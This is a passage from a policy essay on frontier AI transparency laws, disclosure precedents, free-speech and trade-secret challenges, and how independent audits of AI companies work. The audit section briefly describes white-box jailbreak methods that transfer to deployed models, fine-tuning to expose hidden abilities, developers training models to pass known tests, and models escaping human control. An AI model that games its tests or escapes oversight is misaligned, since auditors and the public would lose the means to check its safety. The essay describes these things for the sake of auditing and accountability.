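Ben-Shahar and Schneider were mainly writing about ordinary people who face an unfamiliar decision and a better-informed seller. If SB 53 depended on ChatGPT users reading safety frameworks before typing a question, it would probably fail for the reasons they give. But frontier AI disclosures have a much smaller audience of watchdogs, reporters, researchers, rival companies and officials, who read such documents as part of their jobs and can briefly tell others what they find. The two indices are examples of this work.

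In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The Midas Project asked where these evaluations were, as Brittney Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A Google spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then that Google had run additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

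The watchdog had read closely and asked a good question, but it could not make Google produce the additional evaluations. The third premise requires a reader who can act, and for frontier AI the people most likely to read the disclosures often lack that power. A state attorney general can issue subpoenas but has many other matters to attend to.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil offer a more hopeful account in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of 18 transparency policies. They describe a cycle in which a company discloses something, users consider it in decisions they were going to make anyway, and the company notices their choices changing and changes what it does in response. A policy tends to work when people get the information as they are choosing, in a form they can use, and when the company can see their response. It tends to fail when users have to go looking for the facts or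 have no real alternative.

On that account, the most promising users of AI disclosures are business customers, who compare suppliers, negotiate contracts and employ people to ask hard questions. Wan and colleagues found that the three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may therefore reward openness, but none of the three companies builds frontier models, and customers who want the strongest models have only a handful of suppliers to choose from. People who never chose to use a model, such as those living near a water plant it might attack, cannot respond to disclosures by switching to another supplier.

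### Toxic chemicals

The closest precedent for SB 53 is probably the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Manufacturing plants above a certain size had to report each year how many pounds of some 300 listed chemicals they had released into the air, water and ground. The law set no limit on the releases, but it made each plant's figures public.

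James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that listed companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries did. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by about 45 percent between 1988 and 1995.

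That figure, the most quoted fact in favour of disclosure, almost certainly overstates what disclosure achieved. The inventory covered the whole country from the start, so researchers have no unaffected plants for comparison. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, while federal officials were urging companies to make voluntary cuts.

Plants also estimated their own releases. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these reports with government air monitor readings and found that the large reported drops did not always show up in the air. A plant that used slightly less of a chemical could also fall below the reporting threshold and drop out of the data while still polluting. Lori Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) estimated that plants dropping out this way could explain up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in releases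 in Massachusetts.

Even if the inventory's effect is heavily discounted, it would be encouraging for AI, since the inventory, like AI transparency rules, relied on self-reporting and required no particular level of safety. But the inventory produced a figure in pounds that journalists could rank and managers could promise to halve. AI safety frameworks are long prose documents, and two companies' frameworks may not measure the same thing.

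### Restaurant grades

The evidence on restaurant hygiene grades comes from a better research design. Los Angeles County began issuing grade cards in January 1998, weeks after a television exposé of dirty kitchens. Inspectors had long scored restaurants out of 100, and the new window cards converted those scores to letters, with an A for 90 or more, a B for the eighties and a C for the seventies. Some cities in the county made posting compulsory sooner than others. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used these differences in timing to separate the effect of the cards from other trends.

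They found that hygiene scores rose by about 5 percent where posting was compulsory. An A raised a restaurant's revenue by 5.7 percent, while a C lowered it by about 1 percent. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. For years this result was the standard proof that disclosure could prevent harm, and Fung, Graham and Weil ranked the grades among the most effective policies they studied.

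Later research overturned the hospital result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader assembled better data for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the cards arrived, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same test showed the same improvement in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Daniel Ho later served as a senior adviser on the California report. The rise in scores is also less reliable than it looks, since an inspector may hesitate to give 89 points to a restaurant that needs 90 for an A. In an earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A.

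There is still evidence that customers and restaurateurs respond to a simple, visible grade, but no good evidence that fewer people fell ill. The grade came from a government inspector who had looked inside the kitchen, so restaurant grading is a better precedent for audits than for a law under which companies describe themselves.

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart-bypass surgery. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Is More Information Better?* that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, whose health got worse as a result. An AI company is similarly tempted to avoid a test result that would trigger an expensive safeguard. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, wrote that its old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".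 Gallagher reports that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic gave in to that pressure.

### What AI companies have changed so far

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, too short a time to judge it, and it covers every large American developer, so there is no obvious comparison group. The clearest change has been in companies' documents. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits.

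xAI's record before SB 53 took effect shows how little a published limit may restrain a company. In August 2025 its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, saying the limit did not apply to models meant for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. Gallagher, who describes these events, argues that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when it writes and runs code. SB 53 now makes breaking a published framework illegal, so the same conduct would carry a legal risk today.

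In the most encouraging example, which involved no legal duty, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records, publish what it found within nine days and urge other companies to do the same. Engineers at rival companies may be the best readers of a disclosure because they know where to look for the same fault. But Anthropic's response depended on a full public account, which the confidential incident reports under the state laws would not provide.

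### Publishing a weak plan and keeping to it

The main objection to SB 53, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is that a company could comply by announcing, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company that found a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale would have no duty under the law to reduce it, unless its framework had promised to. If the company regretted that promise, it could replace the framework. ARI preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The current version of the act omits that test.

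Large developers are unlikely to publish a confession like the one ARI imagines, and vague commitments are the more realistic danger. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the legal version "significantly thinner" and says it defines levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. If she is right, a company with one of the strongest reputations for safety responded to a law that enforces promises by promising less than it does voluntarily.

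The California report itself gives the objection some support. Its three short examples of regulation that worked are pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. In all three, the government required a level of safety rather than only asking companies to publish their safety practices.

Defenders of disclosure have several answers, and one is that companies care about their reputations. Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top", in which a company that falls behind its rivals' published practices attracts unwanted attention. Wan and colleagues' findings suggest a weaker effect. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that they scored all finished in the middle of the transparency index, and the researchers suspect that big companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one. Fear of embarrassment may therefore keep companies from having very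 poor safety practices but do little to improve them beyond that.

Liability could make a weak safety framework more expensive for a company. After an accident, a victim's lawyer could show the jury a competitor's more thorough framework and ask which company had taken reasonable care. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 1998 tobacco settlement as an example of what concealment can cost. The companies paid an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years, but the settlement came more than three decades after the Surgeon General's report on smoking. Specific promises also expose a company to lawsuits, which gives its lawyers a reason to delete them.

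Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes as a critic of her position, thinks the law's lack of prescriptive standards may be a strength. He argues that the technology is changing too quickly for officials to write good standards now, and that disclosure lets them learn from what different companies try before writing requirements into law. This is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, but it assumes that the state has people to do this work and that the companies' documents are detailed enough to learn from.

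Rules have followed disclosure before. The first toxic-release figures helped persuade Congress to regulate hazardous air pollutants in 1990, and that regulation produced some of the effect that admirers of disclosure credit to publicity alone. Australia's government now plans an AI safety law for 2027, and the Medicare breach strengthened its case, according to Information Age. Illinois added compulsory audits less than a year after California passed a law without them.

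Weak disclosure rules can also block stronger ones, as happened with tobacco. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one mild sentence on cigarette packets, and it overrode tougher state rules. The companies had lobbied for it and fought stronger proposals, such as a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws without replacing them with a federal duty to publish a safety framework. If Congress instead adopted something like SB 53 for the whole country and barred the states from going further, a law meant as a first step could prevent stronger ones for a long time.

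## Objections to compelled disclosure: free speech, trade secrets, security and cost

A disclosure law could make companies safer and still fail in court, or cost more than it is worth. Of the main objections, free speech is the most likely to get a law struck down, and an American appeals court is considering it now.

### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. A law that makes a company publish something therefore regulates its speech, and a judge has to decide how strong the state's reasons must be to justify the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three standards in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

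Courts by default apply *strict scrutiny* to laws that dictate what somebody says. Few laws survive this test. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which roughly means that no less restrictive measure would work.

The *Central Hudson* test comes from a 1980 case about an electric utility and applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary. Many laws pass this test, but a company can argue that the state should have required less disclosure.

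The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised contingency fees to say whether clients who lost would owe court costs. Under this test, a state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial statements if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws that they review under this test.

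The First Amendment test a court chooses often decides the case. Suppose a state orders AI companies to name the sources of their training data. Under *Zauderer*, the state would only have to show that the information would reasonably help customers. Under *Central Hudson*, a company could propose a shorter list. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why it could not rely on voluntary disclosure.

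Judges disagree about where each test applies. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres post notices about their services, partly because it considered abortion "anything but" an uncontroversial topic. Courts have since rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagree about the risk. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a city's notice about radiation from mobile phones.

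### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, free or paid, released in 2022 or later to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. Developers don't have to publish the data itself. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how big they are, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

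xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that California was compelling it to speak, taking its property and enforcing a law too vague to follow. The company has nonetheless posted a summary, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Anthropic and OpenAI have published theirs too, as LawAI notes.

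On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. In the extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to influence the opinions its models express. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this, and said the language about bias that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that had backed the bill. He also thought the list of topics made the law clear enough, and noted that xAI had objected that "dataset" was undefined but used the word without difficulty in its own complaint.

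Bernal was inclined to see the required facts as uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under that stricter test, he wrote, xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", since a fuller record might show that general summaries do little for consumers or that California had asked for more than it needed. California won because xAI had not yet made its case, and the ruling did not find the law valid.

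xAI appealed. It had already set out its best argument that same month in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which urged the Supreme Court to hear a drug industry challenge to an Oregon price-disclosure law. If a state can demand any fact that might help a buyer, the company asks, why couldn't it make Hermès explain who gets to buy a Birkin bag, or make Goldman Sachs publish its junior bankers' hours? The brief quotes Brett Kavanaugh, who warned as an appeals judge that on such reasoning there would be "no end to the information that states could require". Kavanaugh now sits on the Supreme Court.

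Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. The law makes food companies disclose saturated fat because they would rather not mention it. The nonprofit adds that xAI itself likened training data to ingredients in its trade-secret argument. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief supporting California, from a free-speech organisation that thinks courts should review such laws leniently when they help accurate product information circulate.

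The label comparison addresses most of xAI's examples. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose what went into a product, whereas a bank's working hours reveal little about its services. But the statute's list of topics is open-ended, so a developer cannot be certain that covering all twelve listed topics is enough to comply. At the hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. As of November 28, the court had not published a decision and the law remained in force.

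The breadth of the ruling will matter more than who wins. If xAI wins on trade secret or vagueness grounds, the ruling might affect only AB 2013. A broad free speech ruling could also undermine SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Courts in New York and Illinois would not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but several of the biggest developers are based in California. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined the brief supporting California, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

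### Facts, forecasts and safety frameworks

A climate case may be a better guide to SB 53's prospects. On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California laws that business groups had challenged. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

The court let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges saw these figures as facts about a company's operations that work for investors rather like product warnings. They also credited studies finding that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

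The court applied strict scrutiny to everything else. It found the duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions probably unconstitutional, because the figures concern other people's conduct. SB 261 probably fails entirely. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law makes companies predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and then judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court saw these as value-laden opinions on a contested subject, given within a framework the state prescribed.

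The ruling is preliminary, and a higher court may change it. If judges took the same approach to SB 53, they might treat its duties roughly as follows.

| Duty under SB 53 | What the company has to say | Risk in court |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a new model | Release date, languages, intended uses | Low |
| Critical safety incident report | What happened and when | Low |
| Safety framework | Its own procedures and danger thresholds | Moderate |
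| Summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment | Whether a model could contribute to mass harm | High |
| Summary of risk from internal use | The same, for models it may never sell | High |

A catastrophic-risk assessment closely resembles a climate-risk report. The company has to use the state's definition of catastrophe and forecast an event that has never happened, often one that depends on what a stranger does with its model. People also disagree strongly about some of the dangers, above all loss of control. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products pose to children, because it required businesses "to opine on" those risks.

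California would have good replies to a free speech challenge. Deciding whether a model can help somebody make a nerve agent is much less like censorship than deciding which online content harms children. Companies also write their safety frameworks in their own words. In a 2024 social media case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a law requiring platforms to report on hate speech and misinformation, but suggested that a state could make them disclose their existing moderation policies. A safety framework is arguably an existing policy too.

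The Oregon drug case also helps California. Judge Lucy Koh (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, upheld a law that requires drug makers to explain in writing why they raised a price. An explanation can therefore count as commercial speech if it concerns a product on the market. One judge on the panel dissented on this point.

Even under strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an interest as a state can have. California would still need to show that a less restrictive measure would not work, and the patchy record of voluntary disclosure would help it do so. But it has no studies comparable to the emissions studies to show that disclosure makes AI safer.

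The frameworks have a fair chance of surviving in court, but the risk summaries are SB 53's most vulnerable part. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements. A state could, for example, require companies to list the tests they ran and the scores, without an overall rating. Such a law would be easier to defend in court but less useful to readers, who mostly want to know whether a model's developers think it is dangerous.

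Sending the summaries only to officials would not remove the problem. The Oregon law requires companies to report to an agency, and the court still treated the reports as speech.

Winning in court might also expose companies to stricter regulation. In the climate case, the judges suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies report on them. By the same logic, a state that could not make developers describe their models' risks might still be free to set safety limits for those models, which would constrain developers much more.

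### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The law protects it only while it stays secret, so compulsory publication can destroy it. In its complaint in *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI calls AB 2013 "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Simpson, 2026). The company argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. xAI says it makes employees sign confidentiality agreements and restricts who knows where its datasets are, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

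Some precedent supports xAI. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had expressly promised to keep confidential. In 2002 a federal appeals court sided with tobacco companies that wanted to keep their ingredients secret.

Bernal also declined to block AB 2013 on the property claim, and the Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar claim in the Oregon case. Koh's opinion weighed several factors, including whether the companies could reasonably have expected secrecy. They could expect little in an industry as heavily regulated as medicines. The judge who dissented on free speech agreed that the property claim failed, because Oregon law had long allowed the state to release trade secrets in the public interest.

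California has borrowed this reasoning, telling Bernal that xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny". This argument is weak because very little regulation was specific to generative AI when xAI started in 2023. xAI also points out that no secret is safe if companies should always expect new rules.

California's better argument is that xAI hasn't identified any particular secret that a general summary would reveal. OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to about 2018. A competitor could have guessed nearly all of that. xAI answers that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources. That might be true if a company had found an unusual archive, but most of the published categories are far broader. They are also so vague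 that the summaries are less useful to people such as an illustrator, who can seldom learn from one whether a model was trained on a particular drawing.

SB 53 deals with trade secrets more directly, by letting companies redact what they publish and submit some reports confidentially. A company has little basis for claiming that the state destroyed a trade secret if the law never required the company to publish it.

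Companies may label too much information a trade secret. Oregon allows drug makers to mark information this way, and by May 2020 they had done so 4,865 times in 1,112 reports, or more than four times per report. The total had passed 10,500 by the end of 2023, according to a state agency report that the industry cited in court. The state can publish such material if the public interest requires it, but Koh found that it had never done so. Many of the claims may be justified, since the reports cover manufacturing costs and profits. Still, if the state never overrules a claim, companies have little reason to limit how many they make.

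California's attorney general could presumably sue over an unjustified redaction in a safety framework, but the office would first need some reason to suspect what had been redacted.

### Details that could help an attacker

Safety documents can contain details that would help someone do harm. They might describe how a tester got past a model's safeguards, which parts of a weapons project the model handled well, how the company guards its model weights, or what its monitoring tends to miss. Some details could also help competitors build dangerous systems sooner. Anthropic gave a similar reason in November 2026 for redacting evidence from an outside assessment by METR.

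Security is a good reason to withhold particular details, but a poor reason to withhold conclusions. If outside testers defeated a model's safeguards in 3 of 40 attempts, the company could publish that figure and say whether it had since fixed the weakness, without explaining the method. The redaction rules in all three states allow this.

Sometimes the conclusion itself is sensitive, because announcing that a popular model has a serious unfixed flaw would lead people to look for it. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker time to fix them before publishing, and the same approach would work for many AI flaws. A redaction made for this reason should be temporary, but the state laws set no date for lifting one.

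The most important findings are often the most sensitive, so readers could learn least about the models that most deserve attention. A developer can publish its test results in full if they show that a model is useless to someone trying to build a weapon. But if the model is alarmingly helpful, the developer has sound security reasons to redact the results, as well as commercial ones. It has to explain its redactions, but it could accurately write "test results, for public safety" whether the hidden results were reassuring or terrible.

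Confidential reports to the state avoid part of the security problem, but they create another target for thieves, and the Medicare breach showed that government systems can be insecure. It would be sensible for officials to hold only the conclusions and main evidence, and to leave detailed attack methods on the developer's own systems. An independent reviewer would then have to examine the material there and check that the redactions were honest. Illinois will give its auditors that job, and the security objection is a reason for California and New York to do the same.

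### What compliance costs

There are few good figures on the cost of the frontier AI laws. Opponents of disclosure laws often claim that compliance will be expensive. For example, opponents of California's climate disclosure laws predicted "massive costs" for businesses (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

As a rough estimate, a developer might need ten extra people to write frameworks, keep records and handle reports, each costing $500,000 a year including overheads. The total would be $5 million a year, which is 1 percent of revenue for a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold and 0.025 percent for one with $20 billion in revenue. The true figure may be lower, because the leading developers were already publishing frameworks and system cards before any law required them. It will be higher in Illinois once audits begin.

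The main reply to the complaint that disclosure laws overburden small firms is that thresholds limit which companies bear the heavier duties. SB 53 places its heavier duties on a handful of very large companies and only the lighter ones on smaller frontier developers. By comparison, the court in the climate case estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

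This reply doesn't work for AB 2013, which has no size threshold. It covers anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, and fine-tuning can count. Three people who adapt a free model to answer questions about tenancy law and offer it to Californians would have to post a summary of the training data and update it when they substantially change the system. They may not know what data the original developer used, and it is unclear whether they must describe it. Bernal declined to settle a similar question about licensed systems because xAI had not shown that it had any licensed systems.

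Cost is therefore a fairly strong objection to AB 2013 but a weak one to SB 53. California could answer much of the objection to AB 2013 by exempting small developers or letting them link to the original developer's summary.

### One national rule or many state ones

A frontier model is the same in every state, and the effects of a disaster involving one would not be confined to a single state. Supporters of a single federal standard argue that companies should deal with one set of rules, and that the federal government should handle national security questions. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote a draft federal bill that would override parts of state AI law, said that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards "can be better implemented at the federal level", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

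The conflict between state laws on frontier AI is still small. The three laws differ mainly on deadlines, recipients and audits, and none appears to require something that another forbids. A company can comply with all three by following the strictest version of each rule, and sending an incident report to several offices costs little. This would change if many more states passed laws with different definitions.

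People who complain of a patchwork of AI laws are often thinking of much more than transparency rules for frontier AI. Colorado's AI act, which xAI challenged in court in April 2026, targets discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. We can infer little about the burden of publishing a safety framework from differences between laws on hiring software.

Defenders of the states reply that Congress has been slow to act and that a weak federal law would be worse than several stronger state ones. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the "current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

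Steinhauser's condition seems a fair test. A federal law that kept the strictest state duties and funded enough staff to enforce them would probably be better than three state regimes, one of which has barely begun hiring. The cost of duplicated paperwork is a reason to replace state rules with an equivalent, but not to remove them without a replacement.

A federal law would also face the free-speech objection, because the First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states. If the Supreme Court accepted xAI's view that compelled disclosures should normally be subject to strict scrutiny, a national duty to publish safety frameworks would be about as hard to defend as California's.

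## What an independent audit of an AI company consists of

An audit provides the independent check on a company's safety claims that the California and New York laws leave out. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, so that others know whether its statements are accurate or its practices meet a standard. For frontier AI, they also require the auditor to be independent of the company and to have deep access to non-public information. Testing a chatbot through its public website, however well done, is not an audit under this definition.

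### How an audit differs from other checks

People use several related words loosely. The examples below use Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from the water-plant case.

| Activity | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring or analysing a model, a system or the organisation that runs it | Larkfield's staff score a model on 150 biology questions |
| Verification | Checking whether a particular claim is true | An outsider reruns the questions and confirms the score |
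| Red-teaming | Attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses | Hired experts try to get forbidden instructions out of the model |
| Certification | Issuing a credential for meeting a set standard | An accredited body certifies Larkfield's information security |
| Government inspection | Examining a company under legal powers | The European Commission demands Larkfield's documents |
| Audit | Examining systems, records and people independently, and stating a conclusion | An outside team tests models, reads logs, interviews staff and reports on Larkfield's safety claims |

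Auditors may use evaluation, verification and red-teaming, but none of these is enough alone. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, for instance, but a failed attack may only mean that the attackers lacked skill or time. A certificate shows only that a company met a particular standard. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic is certified under ISO 27001, an information security standard. A customer can learn little from that certificate about whether Anthropic's models could help somebody make a weapon.

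Government inspectors can compel a company to cooperate, which a private auditor can't do without a law or a contract. Brundage and colleagues would still leave most audits to private organisations under government oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and that no single institution should have so much power over AI.

A phrase such as "external experts tested the model" can mean very different things. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three roles for outsiders: confirming the company's tests, testing the model with methods they choose themselves, or supplying expertise and labour that the company lacks. An outsider who only supplies labour is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

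### Following a framework and being safe

Homewood and colleagues separate a compliance review, which examines whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and its use keep the risk acceptably low. (They prefer "review" to "audit" for voluntary checks, which tend to be less formal.)

Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to ask every new model 150 biology questions, and to add stronger safeguards if the model gets 60 percent or more right. Its latest model gets 54 percent. A compliance auditor finds that staff asked all the questions, marked the answers correctly and got approval from the right executive, so Larkfield passes the audit.

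A biologist then reads the questions and sees that nearly all of them test textbook microbiology. The main obstacle for an amateur weapon-maker is practical laboratory work. The model gives excellent advice on that work, but nobody at Larkfield has measured this. Larkfield therefore fails a safety audit without having broken any of its promises. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that a test of knowledge about pathogens may reflect general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon.

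Compliance is easier to audit because the company has already written the rules, but some rules are too vague to violate. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before deciding how dangerous a model is. Anthropic could comply with that statement without consulting any experts. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies replace such clauses with commitments of the form "if this happens, we will do that". Until then, an auditor can at least report which promises are too vague to check.

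A safety auditor needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable, and the American state laws don't set one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They concede that there are no agreed detailed criteria yet. For now, a safety verdict would depend heavily on the auditor's judgement, and two competent auditors might disagree.

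### What auditors would examine

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers four categories of risk:

- **intentional misuse**, such as cyberattacks, fraud or weapons development;
- **unintended system behaviour**, from an AI agent that deletes critical files to a model that escapes human control;
- **information security**, including theft of model weights or user data, and sabotage of a model;
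- **emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, or self-harm that a chatbot encouraged.

They compared the list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. Every incident fitted the list except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as ones with Waymo's self-driving cars, and some that did little harm. This is modest support, because past incidents can't show whether the list covers disasters that haven't happened yet. They deliberately left slow changes across society off the list, such as people losing analytical skills as they rely on AI.

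The proposal's most distinctive feature is that auditors should examine the whole company. An auditor who studies only one model can assess it correctly and still draw the wrong conclusions about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

A company runs many models at once, and its best-known product may have much better controls than an internal tool or a version built for one customer. The software around a model also changes. If engineers relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool, the risk changes even though the audited model is the same. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, such as a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation and software that chains many small actions into a long task. A company can also protect its public service well but leave its research servers poorly secured, and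 a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the company's filters.

An audit of ChatGPT alone, for example, could easily have missed the weakness behind the Hugging Face attack, because the OpenAI models responsible were experimental.

Auditors would therefore look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. If a company cannot account for a large block of computing time, it has either lost track of its own work or trained something it doesn't want to disclose. Governance, which covers who approves a release, who can stop one, and what pressures they face, may be the hardest part to audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

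Few organisations could do all this alone. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms highly for compliance work but poorly for knowledge of frontier AI, and they rate AI evaluation organisations such as METR roughly the other way round. Joint teams are the obvious solution, although it can become unclear who is responsible for what when several firms share an audit.

### What access an auditor needs

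In early 2024, outsiders who examined the leading companies' models could usually do little more than send questions and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the best-known case against relying on this. They distinguish four kinds of access:

- **black-box**: sending inputs to a system and reading its outputs;
- **grey-box**: seeing some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words;
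- **white-box**: seeing everything inside the model, including its weights, and being able to retrain it;
- **outside-the-box**: seeing the surrounding information, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

Auditors can prove that a model has a fault by querying it, but they cannot rule faults out this way, because there are far more possible inputs than anyone could try. Queries also test the model together with the filters around it, so a dangerous model behind a good filter may look harmless until someone bypasses the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

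An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer, whereas an outsider would have to guess. Casper and colleagues report that attacks researchers developed this way on open models also worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2. The auditor can also fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples to see which abilities its safety training hid rather than removed.

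Internal access might even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters conservative and liberal users in different ways. Querying the model can only produce examples of such flattery. If a well-designed classifier found no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal state, the auditor would have better reason to think that the model did not adjust to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques are imperfect.

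*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to the advantages of black-box testing. The auditor sees how the actual system behaves, can use the same method regardless of the system's internals, and is less likely to expose the company's secrets. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and does not settle when an auditor needs more. The two positions are compatible, and a sensible auditor would test behaviour first, then use internal access to look for what the queries missed.

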